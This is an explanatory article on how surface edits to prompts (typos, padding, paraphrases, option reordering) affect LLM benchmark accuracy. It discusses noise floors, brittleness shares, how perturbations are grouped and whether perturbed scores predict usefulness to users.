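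The main results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When the researchers asked gpt-4.1 to reason step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. For gpt-5.4, a low level of reasoning removed much of the problem, but raising it from medium to high didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further. Many of the errors the text introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, which reasoning can catch.

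### Different models fail on different questions

Perturbations affect different questions in different models, so badly written questions that trip up every model are unlikely to explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues compared Δᵢ between pairs of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, the questions with the largest drops in one model were barely more likely than chance to have the largest drops in another.

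Random noise could produce a correlation of zero between models, so the researchers also checked whether each model's changes were repeatable. They split each model's runs into two halves, calculated Δᵢ separately in each, and correlated the results. On MMLU-Pro, this correlation averaged 0.73, so each model's changes kept occurring on the same questions. At that level of repeatability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

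Deleting ambiguous questions wouldn't help much. Three judge models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, but the flags were unrelated to the size or direction of the change in gpt-5.4's accuracy. The model's own uncertainty was a slightly better predictor, since accuracy tended to change more on questions it answered correctly only some of the time (a correlation of 0.21). This supports the idea that small changes to a question matter most when a model is nearly undecided, but uncertainty did not predict whether the text would raise or lower accuracy.

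A developer therefore can't collect the fragile questions from one model and use them to predict where another will fail. Even within gpt-5.4, the pattern depended on the amount of text. The changes caused by 10 tokens of invented words correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

### Subtracting the noise floor

A model that picks its words with some randomness will give different answers to the same prompt, and an instability score counts these differences as changes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right. Its accuracy in two sets of 20 runs with the identical prompt will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. Positive and negative differences would cancel in an ordinary average, but they add up in the instability score because it takes absolute values. Choosing the worst tenth of questions increases this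 error, because it selects questions on which the model happened to be unlucky.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, a method that draws repeatedly from data already collected.

1. For each question, take the 20 scored answers from the runs without extra text.
2. Draw 20 answers from these at random, with replacement, as a pretend baseline.
3. Draw ten more groups of two answers from the same 20, as pretend results for the ten texts.
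4. Compute instability and worst-tail degradation as if the groups came from different conditions.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and average.

Every group comes from the same condition, so the result is the score to expect if the text has no effect. The researchers subtracted this expected score from the observed score.

| MMLU-Pro | Observed | Noise floor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, instability | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
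| gpt-5.5, worst tail | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3, instability | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, worst tail | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |

About half of gpt-5.5's apparent instability was due to chance, compared with less than a fifth of Mistral's. Mistral looked about twice as unstable as gpt-5.5 before correcting for chance, and more than three times as unstable afterward.

The subtraction is approximate, and subtracting the whole floor removes too much when a question really has changed a lot. Random variation then sometimes raises the measured change and sometimes lowers it, so it adds little to the average size. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using half of the runs to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so bad luck in the choice could not inflate the measurement. The resulting worst-tail figures were slightly higher than the adjusted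 ones, at 12.0 for gpt-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral.

The same method would work for typos or paraphrases. An evaluator would run the original and altered wordings many times each, in equal numbers, and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats. A stricter test is whether a particular edit changes answers more than an ordinary paraphrase does. *Compared to What?* (2026) applied both tests to experiments that change one detail of a prompt. Of 14 effects that were statistically significant against repeats of the same prompt, 12 were not significant against paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, so it is unknown how much of this difference is due to the choice of baseline. The comparison with paraphrases is the relevant one for a claim that typos are especially harmful.

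### What deterministic decoding settles

Faghih and colleagues dealt with randomness by using deterministic decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. If the same prompt then always produced the same reply, one run per wording would be enough to show that the wording caused any difference between the replies.

Even then, the same prompt can produce different replies. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A user can't control who else is sending requests. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these tiny differences can change the chosen token when two candidates are almost tied, after which the rest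 of the reply may also differ.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and again in a batch of eight identical copies, and the replies diverged at the 58th token. In the three larger batches tested, the reply matched the original. This example shows that divergence can happen, but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied across 12 combinations of batch size, type of graphics processor and number of processors. More precise arithmetic, with 32 bits for each number, removed nearly all of the variation.

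Faghih and colleagues did not repeat the original prompts as a control. They reached the GPT models through OpenAI's servers and ran the open ones on a cluster with three types of processor, so some of the flips may not have been caused by wording. Rounding differences are unlikely to explain most of them, but a second run of the original questions would have easily settled the matter.

Even if a model's answers were perfectly repeatable, a count of flips under deterministic decoding would treat trivial and large shifts in probability alike. Suppose a model gives a correct one-word answer a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, and a paraphrase reverses the two figures. With deterministic decoding, the answer flips from always right to always wrong, even though the user's chance of a correct answer under ordinary random sampling falls by only 2 points. If a product samples its replies at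 random, the probabilities from repeated runs describe what its users get more accurately than a count of flips does.

A model can respond consistently to each prompt and still be sensitive to wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same genetic data with two similar prompts, each asking for a ranked selection of genes. Repeating either prompt produced nearly the same list each time, but the two prompts produced different lists. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference between the lists may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

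Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, prefers averaging over many runs to holding the randomness fixed, which he calls brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. He compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest difference a typical comparison can detect is about 8 points with one run per question, and between 2 and 4 points when averaged over repeated runs. A clean benchmark and its perturbed copy are also paired question by question, so a study with one run of each could easily miss a drop of a few points on a benchmark of that size.

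### How the brittleness share works

Wang divides the variance in a model's results into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from different answers to the same question. Romanou and colleagues use a similar split for perturbations. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variance of the question averages + average variance within a question.

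A question's average is the share of its versions that the model answers correctly. These averages vary because some questions are consistently easier than others. Scores also vary within a question when the model gets some versions right and others wrong. The brittleness share is the within-question variance divided by the total variance.

Take two questions in two versions each.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Variance within the question |
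|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Three of the four answers are correct, so the overall average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between the question averages is

[ (1 − 0.75)² + (0.5 − 0.75)² ] / 2 = 0.0625,

and the average variance within questions is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.1875, and the brittleness share is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds. It would also be two thirds if the model had got version 1 of the second question wrong and version 2 right, because the calculation ignores whether a perturbation hurts or helps.

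Whether a share of two thirds is alarming depends on its denominator. The table compares three invented benchmarks of 100 questions, each with an original and a reworded version.

| Benchmark | Right in both | Lost | Gained | Wrong in both | Drop | Brittleness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 points | 51% |
| The opening example | 70 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1 point | 29% |
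| Hard | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 points | 10% |

In the opening example, 80 + 79 = 159 of the 200 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.163. Each of the 19 questions that flipped has a variance of 0.25, so the average variance within questions is 19 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.0475, or 29% of the total.

The model loses five times as many answers on the hard benchmark as on the nearly solved one, but the brittleness share is only a fifth as large on the hard benchmark. This is because 40 of the hard benchmark's questions are consistently wrong, which adds a lot of variance between questions. On the nearly solved benchmark, the two flips are the only errors, so they account for about half of the small total variance.

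More versions can push the share even higher. Suppose each of the 100 questions has 16 versions, and the model makes only two mistakes, on different questions. It answers 99.9% of the prompts correctly, but its brittleness share is 94%.

Romanou and colleagues found that perturbations account for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models. This figure is a share of each model's inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are unreliable or that it loses half its accuracy. A fuller version of their formula separates out random variation between runs, but it requires several runs of each prompt. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe this share as an upper bound.

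The share of variance due to perturbations also varied between benchmarks. It was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions accounted for most of the variance on ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and MathQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have nearly mastered MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. The arithmetic above makes this possible, but guessing at random could also produce a high share. A model that guesses on every version has no consistently easy or hard questions, so almost all of its variance lies within questions. For the weaker models, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation on GPQA. Mastery alone also doesn't explain why ARC, which has much easier science questions, has a low share. Each model's clean accuracy on GPQA would help to decide between the explanations, since it should be close to 100% if the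 model has mastered the benchmark and close to 25% if it is guessing among four options.

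## How should perturbations be grouped?

Romanou and colleagues point out that a harsher set of edits would mechanically raise the brittleness share, so evaluators can use it to compare models that faced the same edits but not results from different studies. The same problem affects scores for perturbation groups, which are sets of edits reported together under names such as "typos" or "formatting". A group's score depends on which edits evaluators include, how they sort them, how heavily they apply them and how they combine the results.

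### Four ways to sort the same edits

Evaluators can group edits by the kind of change, the part of the prompt it alters, the level of language it affects, or who would make the edit in practice. The table groups six edits to the photosynthesis question in all four ways.

| Edit | Kind of change | Part of the prompt | Linguistic level | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plnats" for "plants" | Typo | Question | Spelling | User |
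| Active voice made passive | Paraphrase | Question | Syntax | User |
| A dash instead of a colon after "Question" | Formatting | Template | Punctuation | Developer or evaluator |
| Options numbered 1 to 4 | Relabelling | Answer options | None | Evaluator |
| Instruction moved above the question | Reordering | Instruction | None | Developer |
| "You are a botany teacher" at the start | Added text | Context | None | Developer |

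Romanou and colleagues sort perturbations into four groups. One contains six word-level edits: typos, dropped small words, merged words, split words and two kinds of extra space. The other three groups, with three edits each, are padding at the ends of the prompt, augmentation (a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase) and paraphrasing. They describe the groups as parts of the prompt in one place and as types of change in another. The second description fits better, since word-level edits and paraphrases both alter the question.

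*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) sorts edits by linguistic level. Its tests cover spelling, capitals, punctuation, word formation, syntax, meaning, connecting words, casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. A few others check for biases, for example by replacing names with ones from regions that are probably underrepresented in the training data. Some edits, such as adding "not", can change the correct answer, and a model passes if its answer changes accordingly. Those tests are useful, but they aren't surface perturbations. The scheme also has no place for option labels or the position of an instruction.

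The catalogue in *perturber* sorts its 68 perturbations into 11 families by what they act on, such as characters, layout or the ends of the text. One family is a control that returns the text unchanged. Some boundaries between the other families are subjective. For example, doubling some spaces between words counts as formatting, inserting longer runs of spaces counts as word-level, and adding spaces at either end of the text counts as padding.

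The catalogue also marks each perturbation as in or out of scope. An edit is in scope if it preserves meaning and a real user could produce it, which roughly sorts edits by who makes them. But "could produce" is a loose standard, because it includes replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which users rarely do by accident.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) bases its two perturbations on the messages that members of the public send. One replaces terms in the prompt with a layperson's wording, and the other puts a false health claim before the prompt. Both are realistic, but the false claim adds misleading content, so a model that fails because of it has a different problem from one that fails because of misspellings.

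### Diagnosis and prediction

To help an engineer find a fault, each group should contain perturbations that probably cause failures for the same reason. The best ways to form such groups are by the kind of edit and by the part of the prompt edited. If accuracy falls when the answer options are reordered, the engineer can check for a bias toward certain positions, while a fall after misspellings suggests a different cause. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) combines the two groupings by applying the same edits separately to the role, the instruction and the worked examples in a prompt. This design can distinguish failures caused by garbled instructions from those caused by garbled examples.

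Grouping perturbations only by how they change the words can miss large effects. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from short texts, small models lost up to 47 points, yet a list of typos and paraphrases would not include this change.

Grouping by linguistic level is also mainly useful for diagnosis. Otmakhova and colleagues measured the share of GSM8K answers that flipped in three sizes of Llama 3.1. From the smallest model to the largest, that share fell from 10% to 2% for spelling edits, but only from 22% to 18% for negation. Someone deciding whether a larger model would fix a problem would want to see those two results separately.

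Grouping perturbations by who makes the change is best for predicting what users will experience. A customer's message may contain typos, missing punctuation and dialect, and these belong together in a forecast even if they affect the model in different ways. Changes to option labels belong in it only if the product shows the model labelled options. Template changes belong in a separate group, because a developer picks one template and every user gets it. The developer can also test and change that template, but can't stop users from making typos. A forecast would then have to weight each edit by how often it occurs in real traffic.

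Evaluators who publish the result for each edit don't have to commit to one grouping scheme, because an engineer and a customer can each regroup the results.

### Whether the question survives the edit

Under any grouping scheme, an edit counts as a surface perturbation only if it leaves the task intact. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the edits they checked kept the answer unchanged and lost no information, but the check covered only four word-level edits: typos, dropped small words, merged words and split words. They left out padding because it doesn't change the words of the question, and had people rate the paraphrases separately for quality. They also didn't check runs of extra spaces, the edit that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score the most (6.5 points), though it is hard to see how spaces could remove information.

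Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, found that far fewer edited prompts passed a check for preserved meaning. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to resemble beginners' English, using rules such as dropping articles or changing the word order, with settings for eight first languages. They also added keyboard typos at three levels. Two team members compared a sample of the edited prompts with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its overall meaning and its key information.

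Between 60.0% and 73.3% of the prompts passed, depending on the language setting. For typos, the pass rate was 88.3% at the lowest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 63.3% at the highest. The researchers don't present the rewrites as samples of how real second-language speakers write.

Lost content turns a robustness test into a harder exam. Let q be the share of questions that survive the edit, a the model's accuracy on clean questions, and g its accuracy on the damaged ones. If surface form has no effect on the model at all, and the damaged questions were originally no harder than the rest, the benchmark still records

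drop = (1 − q) × (a − g).

Suppose a model scores 80% on clean questions and 25% on damaged ones, where it guesses among four options. If q is the share of questions that a perturbation leaves undamaged, the model's accuracy falls by 16.5 points when q is 70% and by 0.1 points when q is 99.8%.

In the GSM8K results from Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 25.1 points in the Arabic setting, and Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, lost 22.4. In the French setting they lost 9.4 and 11.4. These similar losses suggest that the rewriting removed something neither model could recover. If the difficulty lay in reading clumsy English, the stronger model should have lost much less, as it did with the heaviest typos (5.8 points against 18.8). The researchers also limited replies to 100 tokens, so some of the loss may come from longer answers that were cut off.

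A question can fail their check and still be answerable. At the highest typo level, 36.7% of the sampled prompts failed. If all such questions had become unanswerable, GPT-5.2 would have lost about 35 points on GSM8K, six times its actual loss. The pass rate is an average over six benchmarks, so the rate for GSM8K alone may differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. The contrast between 99.8% and 60% therefore comes partly from a stricter definition of survival and partly from harsher edits. Running both checks on the same prompts would show how much each contributes.

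Both checks are weaker because the judges saw the original next to the altered version, which makes a garbled word much easier to read. A model judge can be lenient in other ways. In *perturber*, a judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Stricter checks can change results. For example, a second judge ruled out some of the apparent flips that Faghih and colleagues had found.

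Otmakhova and colleagues have a better method. For their classification tasks, people first checked that each altered text was fluent and contained the intended change. For most kinds of edit, 70% to 90% of examples passed. Annotators then answered the altered questions without knowing the original answers, and the researchers discarded any question for which an annotator chose an option such as "not sure". This tests directly whether a person can still do the task. It costs more than asking a judge to compare two texts, but about a hundred questions per kind of edit would be enough to catch a problem as large as the one in the second-language rewrites.

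### Worst case or mean

After grouping the edits, evaluators have to combine several accuracy drops into one number. Suppose a model scores 80% on the clean benchmark. It scores 79%, 78%, 80%, 77% and 70% on five typo variants, and 75% on one padding variant.

| Group | Drops, in points | Worst case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1, 2, 0, 3, 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Padding | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the same model and answers, typos look twice as harmful as padding when measured by the worst case, but less harmful by the mean.

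A group tends to show a larger worst-case drop simply because it has more variants. Adding a sixth typo variant, for example, can raise the worst-case drop or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. The mean drop could move either way.

Chance also makes the worst case larger as variants are added. Suppose no edit does any real harm, but each measured drop has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected worst case is zero with one variant, 1.7 points with three, 2.5 with six and 3.5 with fifteen. The expected mean drop is zero for any number of variants, because positive and negative errors cancel on average.

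Romanou and colleagues report the worst case. Their word-level group has six edits, while each of the other groups has three. Their appendix gives the drop for each edit, so readers can also calculate the means.

| Model, without worked examples | Word-level: worst | Word-level: mean | Padding: worst | Padding: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
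| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

For Qwen3 32B, the order of the two groups depends on the rule, as in the invented example. Typos and dropped words lower its score by 7.5 and 5.1 points, but the other four word-level edits lower it by 1.5 points or less. For Claude and GPT-5, word-level edits are clearly worse than padding under either rule.

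Their worst-case drops also seem never to go below zero. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, yet the paper reports the model's paraphrasing drop as 0.00. That would happen if they counted the clean version as one of the variants. A reader who sees only the group score would conclude that rewording made no difference to this model, when it helped.

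The worst-case score is still worth reporting alongside the mean. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) used a reward score to rate the replies of Llama-2-13b-chat and found that the best score among equivalent wordings of a request could be twice the worst. A good average doesn't help a user who happens to choose the bad wording. But evaluators try only a handful of variants, so the worst score they find doesn't guarantee a minimum for users. It works better as a warning, reported with the name of the edit and the number of variants tried. The mean is more useful for forecasting, provided that the edits are ones users make.

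"Worst" can also refer to a whole dataset or to a single question, and Sadrieh measures both. If a model answers two of four questions correctly only with one template, and the other two only with a second template, each template scores 50% over the dataset. Choosing the worse template separately for each question gives 0%. Romanou and colleagues look for the edit with the lowest accuracy on a whole benchmark, so their worst case would not show this kind of instability.

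### Whether the groups behave differently

Grouping edits is useful only if the groups affect models differently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues doubt that they do. They ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in a result each factor explains, on their 24 experimental configurations. About 70% of the effects were not statistically significant, and the largest explained only about 0.5% of the variance. They conclude that different types of perturbation are largely equivalent ways of injecting noise. They also note that no single type stood out as the hardest in the table benchmark ToRR.

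Their configurations included no typos and no changes to the order of options, and the measure makes ordinary drops look tiny. Most of the variance in right and wrong answers comes from some questions being harder than others. If a factor has two equally common settings whose accuracies differ by d, around an average accuracy p, it explains

(d² / 4) / (p × (1 − p))

of the variance. A 5-point difference around an average of 75% explains 0.3%. The largest effect they found, for noise such as random strings or tabs on a benchmark called RewardBench, could come from one noise setting scoring about 7 points below the others. That is as large as many of the drops that researchers publish as evidence of brittleness. The analysis also pooled nine models, so an edit that helped some and hurt others could appear to have no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that perturbation types are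 interchangeable.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of edits in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They ran models from four families on three sets of objective questions and three sets of questions about opinions or values. For each question and type of edit, they recorded the share of variants that received the most common answer.

| Type of edit | Consistency, objective questions | Consistency, opinion questions |
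|---|---|---|
| New option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Label substitution | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Misspelling | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |

Changing the layout of the answers had much larger effects than changing the wording. The size of each effect also depended on the model and the dataset, and both interactions were highly significant.

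The figures for option order are suspiciously low. A model that guessed at random among four options would average 0.53 over four orders. A strong preference for certain positions or a larger number of orders could push the score lower. But the paper's main text is less clear about how the researchers scored shuffled options than about how they translated substituted labels back to the original options. If they sometimes compared letters rather than the options themselves, a model that kept choosing the same answer would look inconsistent. Even without the first row, formatting and relabelling had larger effects than misspelling or synonyms.

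The same edit can be harmless in one task and serious in another. Otmakhova and colleagues report results separately for each task. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, averaged over their models.

| Edit | Finding names in text | Working out who a pronoun refers to | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
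| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Names and customs from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |

Most of this makes sense, since capital letters help a model find names, and putting a sentence in the passive moves the people that a pronoun might refer to. The tests had only about 100 questions each, and the averages for the first two tasks include three small models from before the chatbot era, so small differences mean little. The large differences are hard to reconcile with treating every edit as the same kind of noise.

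Edits within a group should also have similar effects, and here the evidence is mixed. Romanou and colleagues say that the trends across their edits support their grouping. Their paraphrases do have similar effects, with accuracy drops that differ by less than 2 points within any model in the tests without worked examples. The effects of padding vary more. Adding five quotation marks at each end lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 16.5 points, while five line breaks lowered it by 1.6 points and five spaces did not lower it. A single padding score for that model would mostly reflect the effect of quotation marks.

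GPT-5's results come closest to fitting the noise account. All 12 edits outside the padding group lowered its score by 3.6 to 9.3 points, with no sharp break between typos, personas and paraphrases. So whether a grouping is informative can depend on the model.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of small models, mainly GPT-2 (2019), on clean and altered text for six kinds of edit, including typos, synonyms and shuffled words. The kinds of edit produced distinguishable patterns, but these were only partly consistent across models. Some edits also changed the number of tokens, so the comparison no longer matched the same words in the two texts. The results modestly support grouping perturbations by kind of edit, but they give no reason to expect one grouping to suit every model.

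The broad distinctions seem real enough to keep, especially the one between rewording a question and reordering its answer choices. A ranking of the groups by how much they lower accuracy applies only to the models and tasks tested.

### Intensity

The ranking of groups also depends on how heavily evaluators apply each edit. Otmakhova and colleagues found that fluent changes, such as new syntax or style, usually hurt model performance more than corrupted spelling did. Romanou and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with typos doing more damage than paraphrases. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also differed in how heavily they edited the text. Otmakhova and colleagues kept every edit as small as possible, for instance by dropping one letter, while Romanou and colleagues gave every word a 50% chance of a typo.

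Two edits applied at the same percentage can differ in strength. Chan and colleagues applied typos to 5% of characters and synonyms to 5% of words. If every word has five letters, typos at that rate damage about 23% of words, over four times as many as the synonyms replace. Unsurprisingly, typos changed GPT-2's output far more.

Liu and colleagues varied the intensity of typos on GSM8K. The table shows each model's accuracy.

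| Typo level | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 95.5% | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| Low | 95.5% | 94.1% | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Middle | 94.3% | 92.2% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| High | 91.0% | 88.9% | 68.1% | 58.1% |

At the low typo level, all four models lose between 1.3 and 2.7 points, and a customer could reasonably ignore the differences between them. At the high level, the two weaker models lose about three times as many points as the two stronger ones. The researchers describe that level as a severe stress test rather than ordinary typing, so it separates models well but gives a poor estimate of what users lose. Readers can't tell from a single "typo robustness" score which level it describes.

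Accuracy does not always fall steadily as a perturbation increases. Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B with increasing numbers of typos and padding characters. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased. It mostly held steady or fluctuated mildly with more spaces or line breaks, but dropped more sharply with more quotation marks. Testing padding at only one length could therefore give a misleading picture of padding in general.

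### Combined edits

Real messages often have several irregularities at once, but most tests apply one edit at a time. If the effects simply added up, separate tests would be enough. Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing the drop from both changes together with the sum of the separate drops:

interaction = (second-language drop + typo drop) − combined drop.

The interaction is positive when a combination of perturbations lowers accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when it lowers accuracy by more. On GSM8K, GPT-5.2 lost 25.1 points in the Arabic setting and 5.8 points with the heaviest typos, a sum of 30.9. It lost 32.2 points with both, so the interaction was −1.3. Across all models and settings on GSM8K, the interaction averaged about zero.

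On other benchmarks, the effects of the two changes did not always add up. On MMLU, combining them lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 11 points less than the sum of their separate effects, while the other three models stayed close to the sum. This doesn't necessarily mean that the changes counteract each other, because a weak model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test soon approaches chance and then can't fall much further. On AlpacaFarm, where a model judge compares replies with a reference answer, the combination did slightly more harm than the sum for all four models. That result is tentative because the excess was about 2 points and the judge agreed with people on only 72% of a sample of comparisons.

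Pairs of edits can lower accuracy far more than either edit alone. Romanou and colleagues recorded a 45-point drop for Qwen3 8B with one such pair. The second edit rarely reversed any of the loss from the first, but they tested pairs on only one model and one benchmark.

The order of edits matters partly because the second edit is applied to the output of the first. In an example from *perturber*, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words produces "HelloWorld", but merging first leaves only one word to capitalise, which produces "Helloworld". Two studies that both report "capitals plus merged words" may therefore have tested different text. With 15 edits there are already 210 ordered pairs, too many to run on every model and benchmark. Evaluators who want to predict performance for users could start with combinations found in real messages, such as a typo in a sentence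 with no punctuation.

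## Do perturbed scores predict how well a model serves ordinary users?

Edits copied from real messages would make a perturbed benchmark more realistic, but the drop in accuracy would still be a difference between two test scores. To show that this drop predicts how well models serve users, researchers would have to compare it with a measure of how well the same models help people. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from studies that examine only part of the link between benchmark scores and usefulness to users.

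### What would count as evidence

A researcher would need a good number of models and three figures for each one: its clean accuracy A, its robustness drop D, and the share U of real users who got what they needed from it. The researcher could then fit the equation

U = b₀ + b₁A + b₂D + error.

The drop would have incremental validity if b₂ were clearly negative and the equation forecast U for new models better than clean accuracy alone.

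Perturbed accuracy could correlate strongly with user success without predicting it any better than clean accuracy does. Suppose four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the clean benchmark, and each loses 4 points on a version with typos. Their perturbed scores predict user success exactly as well as their clean scores do. The size of the drop doesn't help predict which models serve users better, because it is the same for all four.

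Most robustness studies include too few models to test this. With eight models, as in the main *Brittlebench* results, the correlation between the drop and user success, after controlling for clean accuracy, would have to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The threshold is about 0.42 with 23 models and 0.28 with 50. These figures assume the models are independent, but models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so the real threshold is higher.

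User success is also hard to measure, and satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' tasks, found that 57.5% of the conversations with satisfied ratings had failed, compared with 57.3% of all conversations in the sample. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were hardly more informative.

User satisfaction may also vary too little between products for test scores to predict it. A survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between the top three consumer chat platforms, although their leaderboard positions change often. For coding agents, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings with changes in benchmark scores across types of task. The two changes had a correlation of 0.66 when comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet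 with Claude 4 Sonnet, but −0.18 when comparing Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT-5.

### Whether paraphrased benchmarks predict other tasks

The closest test checks whether benchmark scores predict accuracy on other benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models from six families on four commonsense benchmarks and on a reworked version of each. Two of the reworked versions paraphrase the questions, and the other two remove bad questions. Gevers and Daelemans checked how well scores on each version predicted accuracy on eight further tasks, such as working out what someone with a false belief will do.

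For most pairs, the reworked benchmark and the original showed no reliable difference in how well they predicted task accuracy. The clearest difference favoured the original version of WinoGrande, which asks who or what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the original had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for the paraphrased version. None of the commonsense benchmarks was much use for picking a model. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places.

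They also fitted an equation to five families of models and used it to predict results for the sixth. The baseline equation used model size and scores on unrelated tests, and adding commonsense scores consistently improved its predictions for only a few tasks. Adding both the original and reworked scores rarely improved predictions more than adding the better one alone. This comparison comes closest to testing the robustness drop, because an equation that includes both scores also includes the difference between them.

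This evidence is still some way from showing whether perturbed scores predict how well a model serves ordinary users. The reworked scores combined paraphrased benchmarks with filtered ones, so wording alone did not account for the difference between the original and reworked scores. Some tasks had fewer than 100 items, and all the models were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters. All scoring used option probabilities, which can themselves change with format. Most importantly, a model that solves false-belief puzzles may not serve users well. The result does undermine the assumption that rewording a benchmark makes it a better predictor.

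### How test questions differ from real messages

We would have more reason to expect the accuracy drop to carry over to ordinary use if perturbed questions resembled what people type. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 real queries sent to the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system with three synthetic sets. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles. An older model produced the other two by rewriting those questions as keywords and as natural conversation.

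| | Real | GPT-5.2 questions | Keyword rewrites | Conversational rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single word | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Well-formed sentence | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Has a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

The first two synthetic sets each match the real queries on one measure but not on others. The keyword rewrites, for example, are close to the real queries in length, but a far larger share of them are in keyword style.

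The mismatch affected the choice between two search methods. The encyclopedia's system searches about 240,000 articles and declines to answer if it finds nothing relevant. One way to improve the search is to have a language model draft an imaginary answer and then look for articles that resemble it. A faster method tries an ordinary search first and calls the language model only if that search finds nothing. On real queries, the faster method took about a third less time and scored 0.14 higher on a five-point quality scale, but it scored 0.14 lower on the keyword rewrites. A team that had tested on the keyword rewrites, the set closest to real queries in length, would have chosen the slower method and given its users worse answers.

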